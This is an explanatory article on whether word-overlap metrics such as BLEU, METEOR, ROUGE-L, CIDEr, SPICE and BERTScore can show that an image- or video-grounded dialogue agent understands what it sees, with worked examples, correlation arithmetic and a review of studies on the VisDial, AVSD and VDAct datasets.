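# Whether text-overlap metrics can tell if a dialogue agent understands the image or video it talks about

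## What would it mean for a dialogue agent to understand the picture it talks about?

In visually grounded dialogue, an agent converses about an image or a video and should base its replies on what the image or video shows. Alamri, Cartillier and colleagues (2019), in *Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog*, envisioned agents that would assist people with impaired sight, or answer a security guard who asks whether anyone carried a red handbag through a certain sector last week. In the late 2010s, researchers trained neural networks solely for this task. General vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and produce text, now do the same job.

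Having people read and judge every reply a dialogue agent gives is slow and costly. The usual shortcut has been an overlap metric, which scores a reply by how many words or word sequences it shares with a reference answer that a person wrote or approved. Common overlap metrics are BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr. Whether such a score can show that an agent understands the picture depends on what the agent has to do and on what "understand" means.

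### The task and its two main datasets

The agent receives an image or video, the dialogue history (the earlier questions and answers in the conversation) and a new question, and has to produce a reply. It needs the history to interpret later questions. For example, the agent can't answer "Is it facing the camera?" without knowing that "it" refers to the elephant mentioned two questions earlier.

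Most of the early evidence rests on two datasets. Das, Kottur and colleagues built VisDial, the image dataset, and described it in *Visual Dialog* (2016). It holds 123,287 images with ten questions and answers each, about 1.2 million pairs in all. Two crowd workers produced each conversation over a chat window. Both read a caption, but only the answerer saw the image, and the questioner asked questions to form a mental picture of it. When asked "Are there any animals in the image?", one answerer replied "yes, 2 cats and a dog", which is longer than the average answer of 2.9 words.

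Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog (AVSD) does the same for video. Alamri and colleagues collected one ten-question conversation about each of 11,816 clips of people doing everyday things at home, for a total of 118,160 question-answer pairs. The clips average about 30 seconds. The answerer watched the clip and read a short script of it. The questioner saw three still frames, from the beginning, middle and end, and had to write a summary of the events afterwards. In one conversation, the answerer says that a woman is putting on her shoes. When the questioner asks what happens next, the answerer writes, "She stands up after putting her shoes on". Answers in AVSD average 9.4 words, which gives an overlap metric more words to compare.

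The makers of both datasets distrusted overlap metrics from the start. They had the agent rank 100 candidate answers and measured how near the top it placed the human one, rather than scoring the wording of a reply it wrote itself. In *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"*, Das, Parikh and Batra (2019) repeated the reason, that BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE correlate poorly with human judgement of dialogue. They also conceded that VisDial itself probably has many biases for a model to pick up.

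Overlap scores came in through a competition, the seventh Dialog System Technology Challenge (Yoshino, Hori and colleagues, 2019, *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7*). It used AVSD conversations, with 7,659 for training, 1,787 for validation and 1,710 for testing, and agents had to write their replies. The organisers asked five more people to watch each test video and answer the question, then used the four overlap metrics to compare each agent's reply with the resulting six reference answers. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (Kim, Galley and colleagues, 2019) argues for written replies on the practical ground that a real system cannot pick from a small stock of ready-made sentences. *Information-Theoretic Text Hallucination Reduction for Video-grounded Dialogue* (2022) still used the same four metrics as the official ones for AVSD.

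### True of the picture, or because of the picture

Take a photograph of a woman standing at a kitchen counter, and the question "is the woman standing?" The agent replies "yes".

The reply is fluent, since it is normal English, and relevant, since it answers the question. "Her jacket is red" might be just as fluent and true, but it would not answer the question. The reply also has visual accuracy, meaning that what it states is true of the image. An agent can achieve all three without using the image. For example, an agent that says "yes" to every such question also gets this one right, but it lacks visual dependence, because its reply would stay the same if the woman were sitting down.

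Lucky answers of this sort are cheap. In VisDial, 46.96% of the yes-or-no answers are "yes", so a fixed "yes" is right nearly half the time and a fixed "no" slightly more often. The share of "yes" would probably be higher if the questioners had seen the images, because people tend to ask about things they can see. For AVSD, *Context, Attention and Audio Feature Explorations for Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog* (2018) counted 43.07% of answers in the training set as binary. The conversation itself leaks information as well. When the makers of VisDial asked people to rank ten candidate answers, those who had the dialogue history but no image put the original human answer first 30% of the time, against 48% for those who had both. (The second figure is instructive in its own right. People who saw everything still preferred some other answer about half the time, so the reference answer is often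 just one acceptable reply among several.)

An agent's replies can also depend on the picture without being accurate. Asked whether the woman is standing, an agent that confuses standing with sitting will wrongly say "no" when she is standing and "yes" when she is seated. Replies also need to depend on the relevant parts of the picture. The answer to this question should change if the woman's posture changes, but not if the kitchen is painted a different color.

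Accuracy and dependence require different evidence. A person who has the picture can judge whether a single reply is accurate. Testing dependence requires changing or removing the picture, because dependence concerns what the agent would have said had the picture been different, which a single reply can't show. An overlap metric uses only the reply and the reference answers, which are at best a record of what was true in the picture.

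Human grades may also fail to separate these properties. In the seventh challenge, raters gave each reply a single mark from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Yoshino and colleagues report that raters were told to consider correctness together with naturalness, informativeness and appropriateness. A 3 might therefore go to a correct but clumsy reply, or to a fluent one that gets the woman's posture wrong.

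Here, an agent understands a picture if its statements are true of the picture and depend on the relevant part of it, which can be tested. Some philosophers hold that no behaviour, however good, settles whether a system understands. In John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese faultlessly by following a rulebook. We can leave that dispute open, because a blind person who asks an agent whether the stove is on needs an accurate reply that depends on the stove, whichever theory of understanding is right.

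One complaint from linguistics is that the testable standard is too low for dialogue. In *Grounded Agreement Games*, Schlangen (2019) calls VisDial a modest step beyond answering single questions. The human questioner keeps the conversation going, and there is little evidence that the agent keeps track of it. The crowd workers had fixed roles and an easy task, so they seldom had misunderstandings to repair, and an agent cannot learn how to repair them from these conversations. Accuracy and dependence in each reply are therefore only the minimum for a good conversational partner.

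### How to test a metric

Researchers test a metric by having people grade the replies it scores, then comparing the two rankings. Suppose the reference answer to the question about the woman is "yes, she is standing at the counter", and a crude metric counts the words a reply shares with that answer. The grades below are invented.

| Reply | People's grade | Words shared |
|---|---|---|
| A: "yes, she is standing by the counter" | 5 | 6 |
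| B: "yes, she is on her feet" | 4 | 3 |
| C: "no, she is sitting at the counter" | 2 | 5 |
| D: "it is a sunny day" | 1 | 1 |

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), works through all the pairs. A pair of replies is concordant if people and metric put the same one higher, and discordant if they disagree. With $n$ replies there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and if there are no ties

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

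The value of τ ranges from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones, and averages zero for unrelated ones. Four replies make six pairs. People and the metric order five of the pairs the same way and disagree on B and C, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

That value looks respectable even though, in the one discordant pair, the metric scores a false reply above a true one. Three of the five concordant pairs come only from ranking the remark about the weather last. Kendall's coefficient gives every pair the same weight, so a metric can earn a decent value by catching irrelevant replies while it misses visual errors. How well a published correlation reflects a metric's ability to judge visual accuracy therefore depends on which replies the researchers tested and what they told the raters to grade.

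Five-point grades produce many ties, which a common variant, τ-b, takes into account. It leaves tied pairs out of the numerator and divides by $\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}$, where $n_0$ is the number of all pairs, $n_1$ the number tied in the human ratings and $n_2$ the number tied in the metric's scores. If the raters had given both A and B a 5, there would be four concordant pairs and one discordant pair, and τ-b would be 3/√30, about 0.55. Some studies instead report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line.

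### Single replies and whole systems

The same scores can give two very different correlations. Reply-level agreement measures whether a metric ranks single replies as people do. System-level agreement measures whether it ranks whole agents as people do, by average score over the test set. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact forms. Let $N$ systems each answer $M$ inputs, and let $x_{ij}$ be the metric's score and $z_{ij}$ the human score for system $i$ on input $j$. The system-level method averages each system's scores over $j$, then correlates the $N$ pairs of averages. Reply-level methods either pool all $N \times M$ replies or compute a correlation separately for each input or each system and average the results. When Gao and colleagues ranked 32 metrics on a set of summaries, no two of their twelve ways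 of computing the correlation gave the same ranking, and the rankings differed more when the grouping changed.

In machine translation, where overlap metrics began, they agree with human judgments much more closely when comparing systems than when scoring single sentences. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) cites 2018 results for translation into English in which BLEU's Pearson correlation with human judgments was above 0.9 at system level and below 0.5 at sentence level. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a survey by Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), reports that BLEU and ROUGE were originally validated only at system level.

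Averaging explains much of this. Suppose agent P is better than agent Q and its mean score on a metric is 0.05 higher, while each agent's scores for single replies vary around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.3. If that variation is random and bell-shaped, P's reply to a given question will outscore Q's only about 55% of the time. Averaging over 1,710 replies, one for each conversation in the AVSD test set, shrinks the variation by a factor of about 41, so P's average will be higher practically every time.

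Averaging cannot remove an error that is always in the same direction. Suppose Q ignores the video but phrases its replies much as the reference answers do, and this adds 0.08 to its score on every question. Its average also rises by 0.08, which puts it 0.03 ahead, so the metric will rank Q first in nearly every such test.

A metric may also be more reliable for whole systems than for single outputs because it scores only some kinds of reply accurately. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between ROUGE and human judgments of single outputs. Bad outputs rightly got low scores, but so did many good ones. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) likewise found that metrics were reliable at the system level but weakest at telling medium outputs from good ones. Such metrics can rank systems that differ mainly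 in how often they produce terrible outputs, but they are not much help in comparing two competent agents when one sometimes gets the woman's posture wrong.

System-level correlations also tend to rest on very few systems. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), which covers Indian languages, reports a system-level Kendall correlation of 1.00 for most metrics, including BLEU. Every other value it gives for a single task is 0.33 or −0.33, which is the pattern one would expect from only three systems. Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so a metric that ranked them at random would score 1.00 one time in six. Wei recommends at least five systems, the fewest for which a Pearson correlation can differ significantly from zero by the usual standard. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*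 (2021) points out that even a metric that predicted each system's true quality exactly would fall short of a correlation of 1, because the human averages are themselves estimates. It also notes that a high correlation in one round of grading may not recur in the next.

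## How do overlap metrics work, and why can a visually wrong reply score well?

The crude word count in the previous section scored a false reply about the woman's posture higher than a true one. BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and CIDEr use more refined word counts, but they still take neither the image nor the question as input.

### BLEU

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced a metric for scoring machine translations by their closeness to professional human ones. The metric compares n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words. It is based on precision, the share of a reply's n-grams that also occur in a reference answer.

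Plain precision is easy to inflate. In their example, a translation consisting of the word "the" seven times gets full marks against "The cat is on the mat", because each of its words occurs there. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that an n-gram earns credit at most as often as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice, and the precision drops to 2/7. For n-grams $g$ of length $n$, the clipped precision is

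$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\left(\text{count in reply},\ \text{highest count in any one reference}\right)}{\sum_{g} \text{count in reply}}$$

BLEU-4, the usual version, combines the precisions for one to four words. With $c$ for the length of the reply and $r$ for the length of the reference closest to it in length,

$$\text{BLEU-4} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

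Papineni and colleagues chose a geometric mean because precision falls roughly exponentially as n grows, so single-word precision would dominate an ordinary average. BP, the brevity penalty, offsets the precision advantage of very short outputs. For example, the two-word output "of the" has perfect one-word and two-word precision against any sentence containing that phrase.

Now suppose someone asks what color umbrella a woman is holding, and the reference answer is "the woman is holding a red umbrella". The agent replies, wrongly, "the woman is holding a blue umbrella". Six of its seven words match. So do four of its six two-word sequences, three of its five three-word sequences and two of its four four-word sequences. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty:

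$$\left(\tfrac{6}{7} \cdot \tfrac{4}{6} \cdot \tfrac{3}{5} \cdot \tfrac{2}{4}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.64$$

That is a high score. Papineni and colleagues report 0.26 for a native English speaker's translations of about 500 sentences, measured against two references. Translators do, however, have more freedom in wording than someone naming a color.

Two true replies score far lower. "It's red" shares one word with the reference and no two-word sequence. "She has a red one" shares "a", "red" and the pair "a red", but no three-word sequence. BLEU-4 multiplies four precisions, so one zero is enough to give each reply a score of 0.

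Modern versions smooth single-sentence scores for this reason, as *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) explains. One common method adds 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction for sequences of two words or more. This removes the zero but doesn't change which reply scores higher. "She has a red one" now scores 0.23, and the reply about the blue umbrella scores 0.70.

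Unsmoothed BLEU-4 also gives no credit to answers shorter than four words, even when they match the reference exactly, because they contain no four-word sequence. Massiceti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) note in *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue* that VisDial answers are often only one or two words long.

A reply that reverses the answer can also score well. If the reference is "no there are no people in the room", the false reply "yes there are people in the room" has precisions of 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, with a geometric mean of 0.49. The reply is one word shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty multiplies this by $e^{1-8/7}$, or 0.87, giving about 0.42. The true reply "no it is empty" shares only the word "no" with the reference and scores 0.

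The effect of a wrong word on the score depends on its position. If the reference were "the umbrella she is holding is red" and the reply ended in "blue" instead, only one n-gram of each length would fail to match, and BLEU-4 would be 0.81. The score drops about half as much as in the previous example, even though the agent has made the same mistake about the umbrella.

### ROUGE-L and METEOR

ROUGE comes from the evaluation of automatic summaries. Its variant ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has $L$ words, then

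$$P = \frac{L}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{r}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

$R$ is recall, the share of the reference that the reply covers. A $\beta$ above 1 gives recall more weight than precision.

METEOR pairs off individual words in the reply and the reference. It accepts identical words, and also synonyms, words with the same stem and listed paraphrases. With $m$ matched words, $P = m/c$ and $R = m/r$. The matched words fall into $ch$ chunks, which are stretches that run unbroken and in the same order in both texts, and a penalty applies when there are many chunks:

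$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{P R}{\alpha P + (1-\alpha) R}\left(1 - \gamma \left(\frac{ch}{m}\right)^{\theta}\right)$$

The original settings were $\alpha = 0.9$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\theta = 3$. The high $\alpha$ strongly favors recall. The scores in the table use these settings, with only identical words counted as matches, and $\beta = 1$ for ROUGE-L.

| Reply | True? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
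| "the woman is holding a blue umbrella" | no | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| "she has a red one" | yes | 0 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| "it's red" | yes | 0 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| "yes there are people in the room" | no | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| "no it is empty" | yes | 0 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

All three metrics rank the false reply first in both cases. METEOR's synonym matching helps only a little here. If "has" counted as a match for "holding", the score for "she has a red one" would rise to 0.43, about half that of the blue umbrella reply.

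### CIDEr

Nearly every description of a picture contains words like "a" and "is", so matching them is weak evidence of anything. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, therefore weighted n-grams by rarity. Let $h_k(s)$ be the number of times n-gram $k$ occurs in sentence $s$, $|I|$ the number of images in the dataset, and $d_k$ the number of images with at least one reference that contains $k$. The weight is

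$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)} \log \frac{|I|}{d_k}$$

An n-gram that occurs in the references for every image gets a weight of log 1, which is zero. The weights for all n-grams of one length form a vector $\mathbf{g}^n$, and CIDEr averages the cosine similarity between the reply $c$ and each of the $m$ references $s_j$:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \frac{\mathbf{g}^n(c)\cdot \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\|\mathbf{g}^n(c)\|\,\|\mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\|}, \qquad \text{CIDEr} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\text{CIDEr}_n$$

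The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when the sentences share no weighted n-grams. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), which describes a widely used evaluation server for captions, adopts a variant, CIDEr-D, that is harder to game. It drops stemming, caps the counts of repeated n-grams, scales the result by 10 and multiplies each comparison by $e^{-(l_c - l_s)^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $l_c$ and $l_s$ are the two lengths and $\sigma = 6$. Against a seven-word reference, this length penalty leaves the correct reply "red" with only 61% of its credit, and a one-word reply can earn credit only for matching single words, not longer n-grams.

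Vedantam and colleagues wanted to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people would write, which they distinguished from quality, noting that "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like". They tried to match the choices of crowd workers, who compared sentences with one another and never saw the picture. Yet Vedantam and colleagues also wrote that comparison with human sentences captures accuracy, and *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeats the point when it introduces CIDEr for descriptions of traffic scenes. By accuracy Vedantam and colleagues meant precision and recall relative to the references, so the reply about the blue umbrella is quite accurate in their sense.

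### SPICE and BERTScore

Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, argued that shared n-grams are neither necessary nor sufficient for shared meaning. Two of their captions, one about a girl on a tennis court and one about a giraffe in a field, have the words "standing on top of a" in common. SPICE instead uses a parser to turn each caption into a scene graph, a list of objects, attributes of objects and relations between objects. For the umbrella reference, a correct parse would give four items, or tuples: (woman), (umbrella), (umbrella, red) and (woman, hold, umbrella). If $T(c)$ is the set of tuples from the reply and $T(S)$ the combined set from the references, then

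$$P = \frac{|T(c) \otimes T(S)|}{|T(c)|}, \qquad R = \frac{|T(c) \otimes T(S)|}{|T(S)|}, \qquad \text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $\otimes$ picks out the matching tuples. Synonyms count as matches, but a tuple with one wrong element earns nothing. The result is only as good as the parse. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (2016) shows a case in which the parser took "swimming" for an object and "dog" for its attribute.

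BERTScore drops the parser. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, ran both sentences through BERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, which turns each word (or piece of a word) into a vector that also reflects the words around it. Each reference vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ pairs with the most similar reply vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$, and the other way round. All vectors have length 1, so their products are cosines:

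$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

BERTScore can optionally weight words by rarity, much as CIDEr does. It was designed to recognize paraphrases that BLEU and METEOR miss. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", both of those metrics score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore is also better at detecting when swapped words change the meaning, as when "flights from New York to Florida" becomes "flights from Florida to New York". On a set of such pairs, BERTScore scored a true paraphrase above a false one about 69% of the time, compared with 53% for BLEU and 50% for guessing.

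SPICE and BERTScore still compare text with text. Anderson and colleagues state that they disregard the image in SPICE. Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2019), in *VIFIDEL*, objected to this practice because references can be wrong or irrelevant. One human caption in the COCO dataset reads, "so what else is she supposed to do?" A correct description of the photograph would score close to zero against that caption.

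### Which errors would the newer metrics repair?

Rarity weights look most promising when a reply swaps an attribute, such as blue for red. Suppose that among 1,000 images, "the", "is" and "a" each occur in the references for 500, "woman", "she", "has" and "one" each for 200, "holding" for 100, "red" and "blue" each for 50, and "umbrella" for 10. Counting only single words, CIDEr then gives the reply with the blue umbrella 0.77, compared with 0.86 if all words had equal weight. The true reply "she has a red one" gets 0.36. The weights penalize the error more, but the largest weight falls on "umbrella", which the agent could copy from the question.

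If the 10 and 50 were swapped, so that "red" and "blue" were the rare words and "umbrella" the more common one, the true reply would score higher on single words, 0.64 to 0.46. But CIDEr also averages in the longer sequences, and if those all have the same weight, the full scores are 0.21 for the true reply and 0.56 for the false one.

SPICE isolates the wrong color in one tuple, (umbrella, blue). The other three tuples match, so the false reply scores 0.75. "She has a red one" scores 0 because it describes a red "one" rather than a red umbrella. BERTScore has difficulty telling colors apart because its word vectors are learned from the contexts words appear in, and colors appear in much the same contexts. If "red" and "blue" had a similarity of 0.9 and every other word matched perfectly, the false reply would score 0.99.

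Zhang and colleagues themselves found this weakness with factual errors. They compared how people and BERTScore ranked 560 translations by similarity to their references. One translation had replaced "the German language" with "English". People ranked it 558th, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another had changed "Monday night" to "the night of Tuesday", and people ranked it 413th while BERTScore ranked it 135th.

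A wrong count has much the same effect. "There are three dogs on the sofa" gets a BLEU-4 of 0.49 against "there are two dogs on the sofa", and changing "three" to "twelve" gives the same score. Rarity weights help little with small numbers, which are common words and probably the numbers agents confuse most. SPICE treats a number as an attribute, so a miscount of any size makes only one tuple wrong. But SPICE also gives a separate score for each type of tuple. In the 2015 COCO captioning contest, the best system scored 0.063 on colors against 0.055 for human captions, but no system got above 0.033 on counts, where the human captions scored 0.095. A developer could learn from these scores, but not from BLEU, that the systems were poor at counting. BERTScore does not solve the problem of miscounts, since number words also occur in similar contexts.

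The newer metrics can be worse than the older ones at detecting a reversed yes or no. CIDEr gives common words low weights, and "yes" and "no" are common in the references because these datasets contain so many yes-or-no questions. If "no" occurs in the references for one question in five, its weight is about 1.6, against 4.6 for a word that occurs in one in a hundred. SPICE represents objects, attributes and relations, but not denial. If the parser discards "yes" and "no", then "yes there are people in the room" and its reference yield the same three tuples, (people), (room) and (people, in, room), and the false reply gets the maximum score of 1. BERTScore may register some of the difference, because the vector for "people" shifts a little when "no" comes before it. But most of the words still have a near-identical match, and rarity weighting would again give "yes" and "no" little weight.

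BERTScore works best on true answers that are worded differently from the reference, and it would probably give "she has a red one" much more credit than BLEU does. CIDEr's weights cannot help when the words differ, and SPICE helps only when its dictionary lists them as synonyms. Even BERTScore misses paraphrases that take some calculation to recognize. For example, one translation gave a man's height as 1.80 metres where the reference had 5ft 11in. People ranked it 124th out of 560, but BERTScore ranked it 551st.

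Dialogue makes scoring harder in two ways. First, replies depend on the question, and a metric that doesn't use the question cannot identify "it" in "it's red" as the umbrella. Second, a question may have several true answers with different meanings. If asked what a man in a kitchen is doing, one person might write "cooking dinner" and another "talking to his daughter". Similarity of meaning is then the wrong thing to measure, although more references can cover some of the alternatives.

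Better embeddings may ease the trade-off between accepting paraphrases and catching visual errors, but they will not remove it. To accept "imported" for "foreign", a metric has to tolerate substitutions between related words. Most visual errors are also substitutions between related words, such as "red" for "blue", "two" for "three", or "standing" for "sitting", and whether a given substitution matters depends on the picture.

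### When averaging cancels the errors

Papineni and colleagues did not expect BLEU to score single sentences accurately. A footnote gives the example of a system that writes "East Asian economy" when all the references have "economy of East Asia", and so loses heavily on the longer n-grams even though the meaning is the same. They argued that such effects cancel in comparisons between systems, because BLEU scores all systems the same way and the references come from translators with different styles. Scoring a whole test set also avoids most zero scores, because BLEU adds up the matches over all replies before it divides, and some reply will nearly always contain a matching four-word sequence.

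Whether this works for visual errors depends on how the agents phrase their replies. If every question in a test set asked for a color and every reference followed the pattern of the umbrella sentence, BLEU-4 over the whole set would be as follows.

| How the agent phrases its replies | Colors it gets right | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| full sentences, like the references | 95% | 0.98 |
| full sentences, like the references | 60% | 0.86 |
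| full sentences, like the references | 0% | 0.64 |
| "she has a red one" | 100% | 0 |

Among the agents that write full sentences, each wrong color loses the same n-grams, so the ranking follows accuracy. The 0.64 that seemed high for a single wrong reply is the lowest score these agents can get. The agent that words its replies in its own way is always right but comes last, and adding more questions of this kind doesn't change that. Real references vary more, so real gaps are smaller, but an agent whose style is further from the references still loses points for reasons unrelated to the picture.

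The 2015 COCO contest suggests that such biases remain even when scores are averaged over many images. Human judges rated human-written captions above those of all 15 competing systems. Over the same 1,000 images, METEOR ranked the human captions 4th and CIDEr ranked them 7th, while SPICE ranked them first. Style is a likely reason, since the systems had learned from COCO captions and could use the most typical phrasing, while each person wrote in their own way. The same bias could distort any comparison between an agent trained on AVSD answers, which has seen thousands of examples of the references' style, and a general vision-language model that has not.

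## How closely do overlap scores agree with people's judgements?

Much of the doubt about overlap metrics in dialogue goes back to a text-only experiment by Liu and colleagues. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system, and gathered five possible replies for each: one written by a person, three generated by dialogue systems of the time, and one picked at random from elsewhere in the data. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department graded how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The table gives Spearman correlations with those grades. Like Kendall's, these correlations compare two rankings.

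| | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 (sequences of up to two words) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With 100 replies per dataset, a metric unrelated to people's grades would usually have a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2 by chance. Every metric falls inside that range on Ubuntu, as do METEOR and ROUGE-L on Twitter. Only BLEU on Twitter had a correlation with the grades that chance would rarely produce.

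Even that agreement was fragile. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth, so its 0.34 correlation comes almost entirely from smoothing, which gives tiny scores for matching one or two words. When Liu and colleagues deleted punctuation and very common words before scoring, BLEU-2's correlation with people's ratings dropped from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU-1, which counts single words, was also higher for replies close in length to the reference, averaging 0.17 against 0.10 for the others, though people rated the two groups about the same.

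These results may not carry over to dialogue about pictures. In open chat, a suggestion to see a film has many sensible replies, most of which share no words with the one in the dataset. A question like "What color is the umbrella?" has far fewer, and Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better on constrained tasks. Their raters also judged whether a reply suited the conversation, not whether it was true.

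### Raters who could check the video

In *A Video-grounded Dialogue Dataset and Metric for Event-driven Activities*, Imrattanatrai, Asada and colleagues (2025) ran a test in which the raters did have something to check. Their dataset, VDAct, has 3,000 conversations about 1,000 simulated videos of a character doing household tasks, such as cleaning a television or putting slippers away. The videos average about four minutes, compared with half a minute in AVSD, and many questions are about the order of events.

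The agent was VideoLLaMA2, an open vision-language model, in two versions, one used as released (frozen) and one trained further on VDAct conversations (fine-tuned). Three annotators graded the replies in 90 conversations, about 900 turns, as incorrect (1), partially correct (2) or correct (3). They were told to compare each reply with the reference answer and also to check the video and the dialogue history. Imrattanatrai and colleagues used the majority grade and dropped replies to which all three annotators gave different grades. The correlations are Kendall's τ-b.

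| Metric | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| ROUGE | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| METEOR | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| SPICE | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| LAVE | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| VDEval | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The overlap metrics agreed somewhat with people's judgements of correctness here, more than Liu and colleagues found for the Ubuntu chats, but much less than the two model judges at the bottom of the table. LAVE, the older judge, prompts a language model with the question, the reference answer and the reply to get a grade from 1 to 3 and a reason. VDEval, which Imrattanatrai and colleagues introduced, adds the earlier questions and answers, the judge's grades and reasons for those answers, and a written summary of what happens in the video.

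The summary is possible because the videos are simulations, and the simulator records every event, for example that the character walked to the bathroom, closed the door and sat down. A template turns those records into sentences, and GPT-4o-mini, the language model that also does the grading, condenses them. VDEval never receives the video. In one case the reply said a book came from a shelf in the living room, a detail missing from the reference. LAVE gave the reply a 1, while VDEval gave it a 3 because the summary confirmed the shelf. The summary can also make a score too high. When a question asked about a picture on the bedroom wall, the reference answer was the Mona Lisa and the agent replied that it couldn't tell. VDEval gave full marks because the summary didn't identify the picture either.

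Most of the improvement over BLEU doesn't come from the summary, though. LAVE has no more information about the video than BLEU does, only the question in addition to the reference answer, and it already reaches 0.67 and 0.69. On this dataset the reference answers seem to contain most of what a judge needs, and counting shared words fails to extract it. (The raters had the reference answers in front of them as well, which probably helps every metric that relies on them.)

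Part of the gap is arithmetic. With only three grades, many pairs of replies tie in the human ratings. A metric that gives nearly every reply its own score can't reproduce those ties, and the highest τ-b it can reach is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_0-n_1}{n_0}}$$

where $n_0$ is again the number of all pairs and $n_1$ the number tied in the human ratings. If the raters used the three grades equally often, about a third of the pairs would tie, and the ceiling would be roughly 0.82. LAVE and VDEval use the same three grades as the raters, so they could reach 1. Dividing METEOR's values by 0.82 would raise them to 0.38 and 0.52, still well short of either judge.

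### When agents phrase their replies differently

Imrattanatrai and colleagues also scored GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-pro, two proprietary models from 2024, on the whole test set. All scores below are percentages. An agent whose replies were all partially correct would score 50 on VDEval.

| Agent | Video frames | BLEU | METEOR | VDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2, fine-tuned | 8 | 11.8 | 40.9 | 43.1 |
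| VideoLLaMA2, frozen | 8 | 7.0 | 32.2 | 32.9 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 6.4 | 28.1 | 41.3 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 16 | 1.8 | 19.0 | 37.8 |

The frozen VideoLLaMA2 has almost four times Gemini's BLEU score but scores five points lower on VDEval. This is part of a pattern in the full results, which cover twelve combinations of model, training and number of frames. Among the eight that use open models, BLEU and VDEval rank 26 of the 28 pairs in the same order. But when the four frozen open models are compared with the four proprietary ones, the two metrics rank 14 of the 16 pairs in opposite orders.

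People graded only VideoLLaMA2's replies, so the reversal is a disagreement between two automatic scores. VDEval runs on a relative of GPT-4o and might favor GPT-4o's replies, but such a bias wouldn't obviously help Gemini. The case against BLEU here is indirect because it relies on VDEval, but it is strong because VDEval agreed with people much better than BLEU did on the replies they graded.

Phrasing is the most likely cause. Six crowd workers wrote all the VDAct conversations, and fine-tuned models were trained on 2,400 of them. Imrattanatrai and colleagues then kept the checkpoint with the best SPICE score, which selects for closeness to the reference answers. GPT-4o and Gemini were not fine-tuned on these conversations. Gemini's replies were probably also short, since it scored badly on both BLEU and METEOR. Long replies would have hurt BLEU more than METEOR, which favors recall.

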